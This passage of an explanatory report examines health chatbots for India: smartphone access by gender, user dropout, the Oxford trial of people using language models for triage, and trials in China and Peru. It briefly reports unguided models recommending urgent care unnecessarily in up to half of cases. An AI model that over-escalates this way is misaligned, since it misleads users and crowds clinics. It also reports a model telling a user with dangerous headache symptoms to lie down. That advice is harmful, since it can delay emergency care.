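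A chatbot can answer in perfect Hindi and still give advice that is wrong for India. A fever during the monsoon might be dengue, and ibuprofen, often used for fever elsewhere, can worsen bleeding in people with dengue. Someone with a cough that lasts more than two weeks should be tested for tuberculosis. Users who send short messages may not mention where they live or what season it is there.

The African studies suggest that models can answer questions about locally common diseases well. In Rwanda, where malaria was the largest named subject, Gemini-2's lowest score on any subject (4.32) was higher than the general practitioners' best (3.99). In Kenya, o3 averaged 4.86 for taking account of regional, cultural and resource limits, and the doctors averaged 4.33. India's mix of diseases differs from that of either country but is much better documented.

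When Jha and colleagues first used Gemini Pro to score their assistant's answers, it marked India-specific guidelines as incorrect and penalised the assistant for saying that it didn't know. Gemini's scores agreed much more closely with the experts' once the team gave it the relevant passages and told it to check the answers against them. A general chatbot that answers patients without such passages could make the same mistake about Indian guidelines.

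Treatment also has to be available. Mwaniki and colleagues point out that naming the right drug is useless if a rural clinic doesn't stock it. In Nepal, Sharma and colleagues counted an answer as culturally inappropriate if, for example, it recommended a contraceptive not sold there. Only 0.22 per cent of answers had a cultural fault of any kind. But a specialist who knows which products are sold in the country still doesn't know whether a particular village has them in stock.

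The questions in Samiksha show how closely health is tied to food and family. People asked how to get more iron without eating meat, whether someone with low blood pressure can fast for the festival of Shivratri, and whether papaya leaves help with dengue. One Hindi speaker wrote that older women at home say to breastfeed straight after birth, but hospital doctors prevent it. The World Health Organization recommends starting within an hour of birth, so the older women are usually right, and a model that always followed hospital practice would give the wrong advice.

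Questions that hint at sex selection or violence are harder still. Indian law bans tests to find out the sex of a fetus because some families use them to abort girls. Jha and colleagues therefore don't allow their assistant to speculate about a fetus's sex. If a woman writes that she has two daughters and asks what to eat to have a boy, a flat refusal would obey the rule but miss the chance to tell her that diet makes no difference and to ask whether her family is pressuring her.

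The assistant also has a fixed reply for domestic violence, but gives it only if the woman mentions the violence explicitly. If she asks only whether a fall could have hurt the baby, the software may treat her question as purely medical, whereas an ASHA visiting her at home might notice bruises. The Nepali study offers little evidence on this because sexual violence was its least discussed subject, and people in a group workshop had good reason not to bring it up.

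## Who can reach a chatbot: phones, gender, literacy and voice

A health chatbot can help only people who are able to ask it a question. Most Indian households now have a smartphone, but many household members, especially women, have to borrow it. A WhatsApp service therefore reaches fewer people than the household figure suggests, and many of those it reaches use a borrowed phone.

### Owning and borrowing a phone

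In early 2025, government interviewers asked 34,950 households about phones and the internet. The table gives percentages for people aged 15 and over, taken from the Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025). "Use" means use in the previous three months. The last row is calculated by multiplying the share who own a phone by the share of owners who have a smartphone.

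| | Rural women | Rural men | Urban women | Urban men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household has a smartphone (share of households) | 82.1 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Used a mobile phone | 76.3 | 89.5 | 86.8 | 95.0 |
| Used the internet | 57.6 | 72.1 | 74.0 | 85.5 |
| Sent a message with an attached file | 50.9 | 67.2 | 65.8 | 79.1 |
| Own a mobile phone | 48.4 | 80.7 | 71.8 | 90.0 |
| Own a smartphone | 36.6 | 63.9 | 61.9 | 80.5 |

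More rural women use the internet than own any kind of phone. At least 21 in 100 rural women used the internet without owning a smartphone, most of them presumably on a relative's. The survey counts a shared phone as belonging to whoever uses it most, so a woman who uses her husband's phone for an hour in the evening isn't counted as its owner.

Young women have nearly caught up with young men in using the internet. Among rural people aged 15 to 29, 89.8 per cent of women and 95.4 per cent of men had been online, but only 56.9 per cent of the women owned a phone, compared with 81.2 per cent of the men. Only about 40 per cent of rural women aged 30 and over had been online, assuming that under-30s make up about a third of rural women over 15. Diabetes and high blood pressure become common after 30, so the women who can most easily reach a chatbot are the least likely to have a chronic illness.

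Women's phone ownership also varied widely by state in the same survey, from 39 per cent in Chhattisgarh to 92 per cent in Goa and Ladakh, according to the exam-coaching site PWOnlyIAS's *Comprehensive Modular Survey*. The ministry warns that its state samples are small, though chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Madhya Pradesh, where Das and colleagues found such poor care and where the state now offers pregnant women a chatbot on WhatsApp, was near the bottom at 42.4 per cent. A chatbot there could improve a lot on existing care, but most women would have to borrow a phone to use it.

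Poorer families also have fewer phones to share. Outlook Money reports an average of 1.5 phones per household in the poorest group and 2.9 in the richest. In a poor family of five with one smartphone, a mother may get to use it only after her husband and a son who needs it for school.

These figures are changing fast. In 2019–21, 33.3 per cent of Indian women aged 15 to 49 had ever used the internet. By 2023–24 the share was 64.3 per cent, according to the International Institute for Population Sciences' *National Family Health Survey (NFHS-6), 2023-24* (2026), which interviewed more than 716,000 women. In Bihar it rose from 20.6 to 58.4 per cent, according to The Quint's *NFHS-6*. But "ever used" includes women who have been online only once, on someone else's phone. Across South Asia, 51 per cent of women used mobile internet in 2025, up from 17 per cent in 2017, but 330 million still did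 not, according to *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (Catalfamo, 2026), published by the mobile operators' association GSMA.

Outlook Money reports that 35.6 per cent of working-age women and 57.6 per cent of men use the internet. These figures are so far below those in the official surveys that they probably come from a different question or sample.

### Typing, speaking and being alone with the phone

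Going online doesn't require much reading. Using the internet only for entertainment is 10 percentage points more common among women than among men, according to *Digital dreams, gendered realities*, an analysis by CEDA at Ashoka University. Someone who can find a song on YouTube may be unable to type a sentence about bleeding in pregnancy. In the family health survey, 31 per cent of rural girls and women aged six and over had never been to school, and only 40 per cent of rural women aged 15 to 49 had ten or more years of schooling.

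Neither survey's published results show how many people can type a question. The closest measure is sending a message with a file attached, which is about as hard as sending a voice note or a photo of a prescription. Half of rural women said they had done it, though the interviewers didn't test anyone. *Lessons from the Frontier* (Djimeu Wouabe, Handigol and Vickers, 2025) describes the same problem with a chatbot in Peru for patients recovering from breast cancer surgery. All of the patients had a phone and data, but several lacked the skills to use the chatbot.

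Privacy is harder to measure. A woman who borrows her husband's phone may have to say why she wants it, and the exchange stays in the chat unless she knows how to delete it. If the reply arrives after she has returned the phone, he may read it. This matters much more for a question about contraception he opposes, or about his violence, than for one about calcium tablets. GiveDirectly's users in Rwanda confided in a chatbot about their marriages, but many of them had just acquired a smartphone and so may not have needed to borrow one.

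The family health survey found that 57.4 per cent of rural women aged 15 to 49 have a mobile phone that they themselves use. This figure includes basic phones and phones that other people may also open. In the same group, 36.6 per cent own a smartphone, and probably fewer can use an app-based service in private whenever they need to.

### Signing up and dropping out

Even people who can use a chatbot often stop using it. *Chatbot-based health interventions in low- and middle-income countries* (Klapow, Zinser and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,293 caregivers in Jamaica, Malaysia and the Philippines who enrolled in ParentText, a five-week parenting course on WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. The median participant stayed for two days and finished one module. Nearly 94 per cent completed less than a quarter of the content, and in two of the three countries fewer than one in five were still active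 on day 7.

A programme that reported only enrolment would have counted all 1,293 as reached. Klapow and colleagues propose also measuring "effective access", or whether people can take part as often as the service requires. Some of the obstacles they found had little to do with the caregivers' interest. The course sent too many messages, signing up was awkward, and the platforms limit how organisations can follow up with people who stop replying. WhatsApp, for example, lets an organisation write freely to a user for only 24 hours after the user's last message. After that, the organisation can send only templates that WhatsApp has approved. A mother whose phone is with her husband for two days can therefore drop out without having decided to.

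A panel identified 23 barriers and suggested 29 changes, 69 per cent of which it rated as highly feasible in poorer countries. Klapow and colleagues are now testing the changes in another trial. They mainly advise designers to check that people who stop replying can rejoin, to send fewer messages without cutting the content, and to plan from the start how to re-engage people who drop out.

ParentText is a rule-based chatbot with 37 prepared modules, according to *Exploring the Association Between Behavioral Determinants and Intention to Use*, a South African study of the same service. It doesn't use a language model, and one that answered whatever a parent asked might hold people's attention better. Dropping out also matters less for a service that answers questions than for a course, because a woman who asks about her tablets and gets a good answer has what she came for, even if she never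 returns. The ParentText results are more worrying for pregnancy services, which can catch a danger sign only if women keep writing for months.

In 2020, a project in Pakistan enrolled 2,202 caregivers at immunisation centres to use *Bablibot*, a chatbot about childhood vaccines. Only 210 of them, fewer than one in ten, sent it a message, although the project sent out more than 100,000 promotional texts, according to *Development and feasibility testing of an artificially intelligent chatbot*. Another 467 people heard about it in other ways and used it without having enrolled at a centre. These figures show that enrolment counts can overstate use, but because Bablibot predates today's models, they are a poor guide to how many people would use a current chatbot.

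### How coverage shrinks

Of every 1,000 rural Indian women aged 15 and over, about 820 live in a household with a smartphone. In the past three months, 576 used the internet and 509 sent a message with a file attached, so about half could probably send a health chatbot a voice note. If one in five of those women were still using the chatbot after a week, as at the ParentText sites with lower retention, about 100 would remain. The same calculation for 1,000 rural men gives about 134.

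It would be wrong to multiply the survey percentages together. Doing so gives 0.821 × 0.576 × 0.509, or 241 women instead of 509, because a woman with no smartphone at home would count against the total three times. The shares are not independent. Each step should use only the women who passed the one before:

coverage = P(phone at home) × P(online | phone at home) × P(can send | online) × P(keeps using | can send)

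For rural women this is 0.82 × 0.70 × 0.88 × 0.20, or about 10 per cent. The middle two shares come from dividing each survey figure by the one before it. This assumes that everyone in each group also belongs to the group before it, although a few women go online outside the home. The last share is the least reliable because it comes from other countries and another kind of chatbot. If it were 50 per cent instead of 20, about 255 women would remain.

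A service could gain most by reaching women who have a smartphone at home but are not online. Bringing them all online would add up to 245 women to the 576 already online, while enabling every online woman to send a voice note would add 67 to the 509 who already can. Whether women with a smartphone at home can go online depends mostly on who in the family may use the phone and for how long, which better software can do little to change.

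### Voice notes, text messages and telephone lines

Voice notes help people who can't write if the software can process their language, which it often can't for Bhojpuri or Maithili. Users still need a smartphone and data. Voice notes also make it harder to ask privately, since a woman in a one-room house has to say her question aloud and play the answer.

Text messages work on any phone, but the user must be able to read. PROMPTS, a Kenyan service for pregnant women, began as automated appointment reminders. Women started writing back with questions, and the charity Jacaranda Health hired nurses to answer them. The service now gets about 15,000 questions a day, and AI helps interpret them and flag women who may need urgent care, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). Indian services have mostly chosen WhatsApp, which leaves out women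 with basic phones.

People can use a chatbot by telephone without reading or using mobile data. Viamo, a Canadian social enterprise, runs one such service, called Ask Viamo Anything. In *Viamo launches offline AI assistant for basic phones*, Okeke (2025) reports that callers dial a local number and speak. Software turns the speech into text, a model composes an answer using material prepared for that country, and the caller hears the answer read out. Viamo calls this "offline" AI because the caller doesn't need an internet connection, but the model runs on a server. In Malawi, Viamo and the nonprofit Population Services International have planned a similar line that gives family planning advice in Chichewa, according to MIT Solve.

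In the three months before the telecom survey, at least 19 in every 100 rural women in India used a mobile phone but not the internet. They could use a voice line but not a WhatsApp service. Another 24 in 100 used no phone. Telephone audio carries a narrower range of frequencies than a voice note, which makes speech recognition harder. Callers also can't scroll back to check a dose, so answers have to be short and the line should repeat anything important.

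Another approach is to supply the phones. In Nigeria, the Gates Foundation and the telecoms company MTN are spending $25 million over four years on a programme that combines AI tools for maternal health with phone and internet access (Gioino 2026, *Gates Foundation and MTN launch AI maternal health platform*). They hope to reach 500,000 women by 2030, at $50 each. A cheap smartphone in India costs about three times that, so a programme there with a similar budget per woman would have to rely on subsidies, loans or shared devices.

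Working through ASHAs spreads the cost of a phone over many people. A $150 smartphone for an ASHA who serves 1,000 people costs 15 cents per person. But each ASHA needs to have a smartphone. Rutunda and colleagues gave one to every community health worker in their Rwandan study, and Khushi Baby did the same in Salumbar.

### The Nigerian hotline

PATH and Viamo's Community Health Extension Worker Assistant (CHEWA) is a toll-free number for Nigeria's community health extension workers, who diagnose and treat patients in rural clinics and often have only a basic phone. The worker calls, describes the patient and hears advice from an AI model.

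The idea came from an arrangement in which these workers could consult a physician by phone. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) cites a study in southern Nigeria in which they got good results this way. Physicians have limited time, so PATH wants to know whether a model could do the same job. In Ethiopia, the health ministry and the nonprofit Last Mile Health set up ten call centres in 2024, staffed by people, to mentor rural health workers, according to Sieger (2025), in *AI to the rescue*.

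The Nigerian trial began recruiting patients on 26 June 2025 in two states, Kano in the north and Oyo in the south-west. One hundred workers were to use the hotline until it had logged about 3,000 patient encounters. Medical experts review the transcripts within the hour. If they find an unsafe answer, an expert calls the worker with the correct information, and the worker then has to reach the patient and change the treatment. Workers also rate how useful the advice was, according to PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025).

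PATH has not yet published the results. More than a year after recruitment began, its web page for the wider research programme, *Large language models for health equity*, listed only the protocol and the launch announcement for Nigeria. In the results, the number of calls per worker over time will matter as much as the accuracy of the advice, because experience with ASHABot suggests that workers may try a tool and then stop using it.

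Good results would only partly apply to India. ASHAs mostly advise and refer, so they would ask different questions. Internet access is also less of an obstacle, since 83 per cent of rural Indian households have it at home. In India, the stronger reasons for a hotline are that some women can't read well or have no smartphone, and that some ASHAs run out of data before the month ends.

### Whether the gap grows

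A chatbot can make poor people healthier and still widen the health gap between them and better-off people. Suppose half of a district's better-off people use one, and each user avoids two days of illness a year. Only a fifth of the poor use it, but each user avoids four days because their usual care is worse. Averaged over each whole group, the better-off gain 1 day a year and the poor gain 0.8, so the gap grows by 0.2 days.

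In general, if *r* is the share of a group that uses the service and *g* the average gain per user, the gap narrows only when

*r*(poor) × *g*(poor) > *r*(better-off) × *g*(better-off)

In the example, the poor would need a share above 25 per cent. Supporters of open access expect *g* to be higher for the poor because they have so little care for a chatbot to replace. Those who would invest in human care first expect it to be lower because the poor can't pay for the test or the bus to the clinic. The phone surveys provide evidence only about *r*, which they suggest is higher for the better-off.

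The same gap can appear to grow or shrink depending on how it is measured, so researchers should choose their measure before they see the results. Between the last two rounds of the family health survey, the difference between men and women in ever having used the internet fell slightly, from 17.9 to 16.2 percentage points. Women's rate rose from 65 to 80 per cent of men's, but women also went from being 1.4 times as likely as men never to have been online to 1.8 times as likely.

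In the most direct test, researchers would offer a chatbot in some villages, chosen at random, and not in others. They would then measure the health of a sample of all residents, whether or not they had used it. The chatbot helped the poorest people if they were healthier in the villages that had it, but the gap between rich and poor still widened if the richest people gained more. Measuring the change in the gap needs a much bigger trial, because detecting a difference in benefit between two groups of equal size takes about four times as many people as detecting an average benefit of the same size.

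ARMMAN could first do a cheaper check by asking a sample of its 330,000 subscribers how long they went to school and whose phone they use. Nationally, 46 per cent of women aged 15 to 49 have ten or more years of schooling. If the share were far higher among subscribers than among other women their age, the service would be reaching mainly women who already had better access to information.

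## What people do with the advice, and whether it replaces care

Someone who gets a sound answer from a chatbot still has to decide whether to wait at home, buy a medicine, see a doctor or go to hospital. Her health depends more on that choice than on the wording of the reply. The doctors who rated chatbots' answers in Rwanda and Kenya did not see what patients would have done with them. A trial at Oxford did study this, and its results were much less encouraging.

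### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through an online research platform between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one scenario, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The conditions in the others included a blood clot in the lung, gallstones, anaemia and a common cold.

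The participants chose one of five levels of care: looking after themselves, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions that could explain it. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on that list.

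The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Share of cases (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
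|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant named one afterwards | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, while the people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using a model, which implies that up to about 48 per cent of the control group did so. The controls were also more likely to think of the dangerous conditions that a doctor would want to rule out.

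None of the three model groups differed significantly from the controls in how often they chose the right level of care. (Some summaries wrongly give 44.2 per cent as the controls' score.) Across the whole trial, people chose correctly 43 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

The level of care matters more to a patient than the name of the illness, but the models were less accurate at choosing it. Alone, they were right in 56.3 per cent of cases, so a participant who always followed the model's own choice would still have gone to the wrong place more than four times in ten. The gap between 94.9 and 34.5 per cent for naming the illness therefore makes the models look more useful, and their users more careless, than the figures for level of care do.

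### Where the conversations failed

The models named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69 per cent of conversations with participants. The participants then named one in at most half as many cases as the models had in those conversations, so more information was lost after the model gave a useful answer than before it.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out important facts. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In 7 of the 16, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. A doctor would normally ask about all of this, since patients often don't know which details matter.

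The models also made mistakes with the facts they had. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply to a user in Britain gave part of an American phone number and recommended Australia's emergency line.

Two participants who asked GPT-4o about the student's headache got opposite advice. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to get emergency care, which was correct because the student had bleeding around the brain. Only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is the detail a doctor would listen for, although South First describes the two as having used the "same words". Still, a severe headache with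 a stiff neck can also mean meningitis, so the first reply was dangerous even without mention of a sudden onset.

When a model named the right condition, it usually named others as well. The average conversation contained 2.21 possible conditions, of which 34 per cent were correct. People's final answers were only slightly better than random picks from the model's suggestions, with 39 per cent of the conditions they listed being correct. Some people asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which kept the model from raising other possibilities. One person explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A few, including one person with the kidney stone scenario, noticed that the conversation had gone wrong and steered it back.

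Afterwards, the people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the controls to recommend a model to friends and family for medical questions. They had done no better than the controls, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a health chatbot helps.

### What the trial means for India and for current models

The participants weren't ill. They could reread a clear description that doctors had written, while a sick person has to describe her symptoms herself. But she can answer follow-up questions from experience, and she has more reason to decide carefully. It is hard to know which of these differences matters more.

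The British controls also had a very good alternative in the NHS website, which is free, written for the public and designed around the services they had to choose from. In a village in Bihar, the alternative might be an informal provider or a web search in Hindi. A chatbot that is no better than the NHS website could still be a large improvement there. This is the best reply supporters of open access have to the Oxford trial, but it doesn't address the two failures in the conversations. Indians who write short messages in Latin script, like the mothers whose messages Khullar and colleagues studied, probably leave out at least as much information as the British participants did.

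The five levels of care would also need replacing. An Indian user chooses between facilities that may have no doctor, cost a day's wages to reach or charge more than she can pay. The right level for her depends on facts about her district that she may not know and the model may not have.

The models tested are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests but think it unclear whether their users will. There seems to be no published repeat of the trial in which members of the public use current models. Better medical knowledge might not be enough. Suppose a current model asked good enough questions to name a relevant condition in 95 per cent of conversations, but people still picked up only half of these. They would name one in about 48 per cent of cases, roughly the same as the controls managed without a model. To beat the controls, the model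 would also have to make its main conclusion clear, for instance by ending with one instruction about where to go and how soon. Current models may well do this better than GPT-4o did in 2024, and a repeat of the trial would measure the difference.

### Tests of triage in consumer products

Newer triage tests mostly leave out the human user. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions, on cases that clinicians had written and labelled by how soon the patient needed care. The chatbot underestimated the urgency of some emergencies and recommended clinic visits for some patients who could have stayed at home.

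*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) responds that part of the failure in such tests comes from how researchers ask the question. This is plausible, because a model that has to pick one letter from a list can't ask when the pain started or add "go tonight if the fever rises". But the tests also present a tidy, complete case, which is easier to assess than a real first message, so a more realistic format could raise or lower the score.

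*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that test cases begin after someone has turned a vague worry into a medical problem, which real users have to do themselves. The paper calls this difference the "preformulation gap". It also compares models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with and without a short instruction on guiding people into care. This comparison was a demonstration and involved no patients. The paper treats failures at first contact as something developers can change.

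One promising approach has ordinary software, rather than the model, make the triage decision. Nurses who answer medical phone lines follow written guidelines, each with a series of questions, and the first "yes" determines where the caller should go. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a model chooses the guideline and answers its questions from a note about the caller, and the software then applies the nurses' rule. This method was right in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent when a model made the decision alone. On 50 cases that a panel of five nurses also assessed, the method was right in 98 per cent and the nurses in 94 per cent.

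The unguided models in that test recommended urgent care unnecessarily in up to half of the cases, while the Oxford participants tended to underestimate how urgent a case was. An overly cautious chatbot might therefore partly correct for users who underestimate urgency, but it would also add to crowding in clinics that are already full.

*ALLMTS* worked from notes that already contained the facts. A version for the public would have to ask users each question, which could help with the first of the Oxford failures. If its headache guideline included a question about whether the pain had started suddenly, the participant who was advised to lie down would have had to answer it. An Indian version would also need guidelines that refer to health centres and district hospitals.

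### Three ways a chatbot can change the use of care

Substitution means using a chatbot in place of care that a person could and should have had. To detect it, researchers need to know both what someone did and what she would have done without the chatbot. There are three outcomes to watch for. Care forgone means someone who needed care and would have got it stays away. Care sought sooner means someone who needs care gets it earlier than she otherwise would have, or gets care she would otherwise have missed. Unnecessary care means someone who would have recovered at home goes to a clinic because of the chatbot. A chatbot can also save a visit by correctly advising a person to stay at home.

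The table gives made-up numbers for 1,000 people with a new symptom, 300 of whom need care. Without a chatbot, 180 of the people who need care and 200 of the 700 who don't need it would see a doctor.

| | Would have gone anyway | Would have stayed at home |
|---|---|---|
| Needs care | 30 stay at home: care forgone | 40 go: care sought sooner |
| Doesn't need care | 60 stay at home: visit saved | 50 go: unnecessary care |

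The clinic had 380 visits both before and after the chatbot (380 − 30 + 40 − 60 + 50 = 380), although 180 people did something different and 30 of them went without care they needed. Attendance figures and a doctor's impression of her waiting room therefore can't show whether chatbots replace care. The 30 people correspond to the harmed share *s* in the break-even calculation for open access, as long as the care they gave up was competent.

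### What surveys show about trust and use

In November 2026, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) reported that 60 per cent of Indians consider online health advice as trustworthy as a doctor's, according to the Hindi newspaper Pratahkal. The figure covers websites and social media as well as chatbots. It doesn't show whether online advice replaces care, because trust can lead to any of the outcomes in the table. A man who trusts a chatbot as much as a doctor will stay at home if it reassures him and go to hospital if it doesn't. People's answers also depend on which doctor they have in mind. A villager whose last consultation took under four minutes, as the average visit did in the Madhya Pradesh study, may rate the two equally more because he thinks poorly of doctors than because he thinks highly of online advice.

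An earlier BCG survey found more doubt. It covered 13,353 adults with internet access in 15 countries in November 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Consumer Preference for Human-Only Care Over AI Increases for Higher-Stakes Medical Tasks* (2026). Nearly 59 per cent of them doubted that medical advice from AI was reliable, according to Outlook India's *India Emerges As Global Leader In Adoption Of AI For Personal Health*. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so they don't show that Indians became more trusting in a year.

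Outlook India also reports that 85 per cent of the Indians in the earlier survey already used AI for their health. BCG's *Consumers Are Ready for AI Health Care* explains that the survey also counted fitness trackers, sleep trackers and diet coaches, so 85 per cent is not the share who ask chatbots for advice. The survey reached only people who were online, which leaves out about four in ten rural women.

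Most people in the earlier survey said they would prefer either AI alone or a clinician who uses AI to a clinician without it. But the preference for a clinician without AI grew with the seriousness of the medical task, according to EMARKETER's title. That pattern would limit the harm from using AI in place of a doctor if people can tell when a problem is serious, but the Oxford participants often couldn't.

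Some surveys suggest that Indians use chatbots alongside doctors. In a Bain survey reported in Outlook Business' *India emerges as one of Asia Pacific region's most AI-ready healthcare markets*, 78 per cent of Indian respondents used generative AI to understand diagnoses and treatments, and 73 per cent used it to prepare for appointments, which means they had a doctor to see. An international survey in EY's *How GLP-1s and AI are changing the way consumers interact with healthcare* found that people used AI tools and search engines to ask for new tests or prescriptions, to diagnose themselves and to delay care. Both are consumer surveys by consultancies. They record what people with good internet access say they do, and offer little evidence about families who share one phone.

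### A chatbot before the consultation in China

The P&P Care trial in China is one of the largest in which members of the public consulted a health chatbot about their own problems. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, enrolled people in 11 provinces and analysed results for 2,113 of them, 59 per cent of whom lived in rural areas. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o mini, first asked about symptoms, medical history, living conditions and mood, much of which the Oxford models had not reliably asked about. It then suggested one to three possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each, and recommended tests or examinations.

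Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, but half of them first had access to videos, each no longer than 30 seconds, on matters such as how to begin and end a conversation. Raters who didn't know which group each person was in then read the conversations and scored how well the person understood their own health needs. The group with the videos averaged 2.95 and the other group 2.34, a difference of about half a standard deviation. This difference measures the benefit of teaching people to use a chatbot. It doesn't measure the benefit of the chatbot itself, because the trial had no group without one.

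The videos look like a worthwhile way to improve what people tell a chatbot. The gain was twice as large for people aged 40 and over (0.76) as for younger people (0.38), though smaller in rural areas (0.53) than in towns (0.73). People's ratings of their own understanding hardly differed between the groups, at 3.79 and 3.72. Without the videos, people overrated their understanding by more than a point on average, which could make someone too confident about staying at home. An Indian service could send similar videos on WhatsApp or have ASHAs show them.

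In the researchers' earlier test on simulated patients, the videos raised understanding by 1.25 points, double the gain among real people. At Oxford, models playing patients named a relevant condition in 61 per cent of cases, also far more often than real participants did. Developers who test a health chatbot only on simulated users will probably overestimate how well it works for real people.

Li and colleagues wanted a control group with ordinary care, but doctors were too scarce and were reluctant to have their work recorded, so the team compared the chatbot's conversations with 110 recorded clinic visits. Raters scored the chatbot with videos 4.13 on diagnosis and the clinics 2.86. The comparison was not randomised, and doctors physically examined the patient in 39 per cent of visits, but a written record largely misses those examinations. The team also reports no unsafe or invented statements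 in more than 21,000 conversational turns, a perfect record that suggests the checks missed something.

The trial didn't measure whether anyone later saw a doctor. It was also poorly suited to showing whether the advice replaced care, because the researchers had told participants not to act on it without a clinician. Another trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, gave patients a chatbot to use before they saw a specialist. That design can test whether preparation improves a visit, but not whether people use a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor, since the patients were already due to see one.

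### A chatbot in place of home visits in Peru

A trial in rural Peru came closer to testing replacement, because it compared a chatbot with visits from a person. Fink, McCoy and colleagues (2026), in *Digital support systems to improve child development in Peru*, enrolled 2,461 mothers of babies in the Andean region of Cajamarca. Depending on where they lived, families got a parenting chatbot for 18 months, home visits every two weeks for the same period, or no extra help. The chatbot's software chose from games and activities written by experts, based on the child's age and the mother's feedback, rather than using a language model to write its own answers.

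At about two and a half years old, children in the chatbot group scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a test of overall development than children whose families got nothing. Home visits raised scores by 0.17 standard deviations. The chatbot would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and the visits to about the 57th. The margins of error overlap too much to conclude from this trial that visits were better.

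The chatbot cost $41 per child and the visits cost $654. For the price of visiting 1,000 children, a government could give the chatbot to almost 16,000 and get about ten times as much total improvement. This favours the chatbot if the budget is fixed and visitors are scarce, though each child who got the chatbot instead of a visitor might gain less.

Human help was part of the chatbot's success. Staff visited each home to set it up and left a booklet. The visit and booklet account for nearly half of the $41. Fink and colleagues describe engagement as high, whereas half of the parents in the ParentText courses stopped within two days. The visit may partly explain the difference. Even so, staff couldn't connect 166 of the 1,174 families assigned to the chatbot, and those families were poorer and less educated than the rest.

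The trial supports using chatbots in India for routine parenting advice where families get no home visits. It is weak evidence for using them for advice about illness, because misjudging a baby's breathing can be fatal, while choosing the wrong game does little harm. The trial also gave no one a reason to avoid a clinic.

### When advice becomes treatment

If a chatbot suggests an antibiotic to someone in Britain, a professional must still agree to prescribe it before they can get it. Indian law also requires a prescription for antibiotics, steroid tablets and many other drugs, but many chemists sell them without one. A user can therefore buy a drug that a chatbot suggested and start taking it within the hour, without a doctor reviewing the suggestion. The Pharmacy Council of India has called for government action to address this danger.

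A woman who has been coughing for three weeks might ask a chatbot about it. The chatbot might list bronchitis and tuberculosis as possible causes and mention that doctors treat some chest infections with antibiotics. If she has tuberculosis and buys a fluoroquinolone, a common type of antibiotic, the drug can partly suppress the disease. She may feel better for a few weeks while it continues and she infects her family. If an interviewer asked whether she had got treatment, she would say yes, although she belongs in the table under care forgone. A study of whether chatbots replace care in India therefore has to record what people bought as well as whether they saw a doctor.

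The same drug shop also affects the comparison with usual care, because the chemist or an informal provider might have sold her the antibiotic anyway. A chatbot that told her to get a sputum test first, and explained why, would have been an improvement. Models can also advise against antibiotics for a cold, which a shopkeeper has little reason to do.

Developers could stop a chatbot from naming prescription drugs. Jha and colleagues similarly designed their maternal health assistant not to prescribe. A complete ban on discussing medicines would go too far, because people need to know how to mix rehydration salts, how much paracetamol is safe for a child, and whether two tablets they already have are safe together. A rule that let the chatbot explain drugs a person already has, but not suggest new prescription drugs, would keep most of the benefit, though users of general chatbots could get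 round this rule by claiming to have the drug already.

### Reported cases of harm in India

In the best-supported Indian case, an AIIMS patient took painkillers after consulting ChatGPT and suffered bleeding. The evidence is a named specialist's account. No transcript of the conversation seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT recommended the painkillers, warned about bleeding or knew of any condition that made them risky for him. People also take too many of these painkillers without consulting anyone. The case therefore doesn't show how much of the harm ChatGPT caused.

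South First opens its report on the Oxford trial with a 34-year-old IT worker in Hyderabad who describes a pounding headache and blurred vision to ChatGPT after midnight, feels reassured and goes back to sleep. The report gives no name, doctor, hospital or outcome, so her story is best read as an illustration of what could happen, not as a documented case.

Doctors in Mumbai said in July 2026 that eight out of ten patients arrive late after reading medical advice online, according to Mid-day's *Mumbai doctors say 8 out of 10 Indians arriving late* (2026). Their complaint was mainly about Google searches. Doctors also can't easily estimate this share, because they meet the patients who came late and blamed the internet but not those who rightly stayed at home, and a patient who came early because of something she read may not mention it. Success stories have the same weakness. OpenAI's account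 of the woman in Indonesia who went to hospital after a warning from ChatGPT supports the opposite conclusion to the case at AIIMS, and the evidence for it is about as strong.

### The missing Indian study

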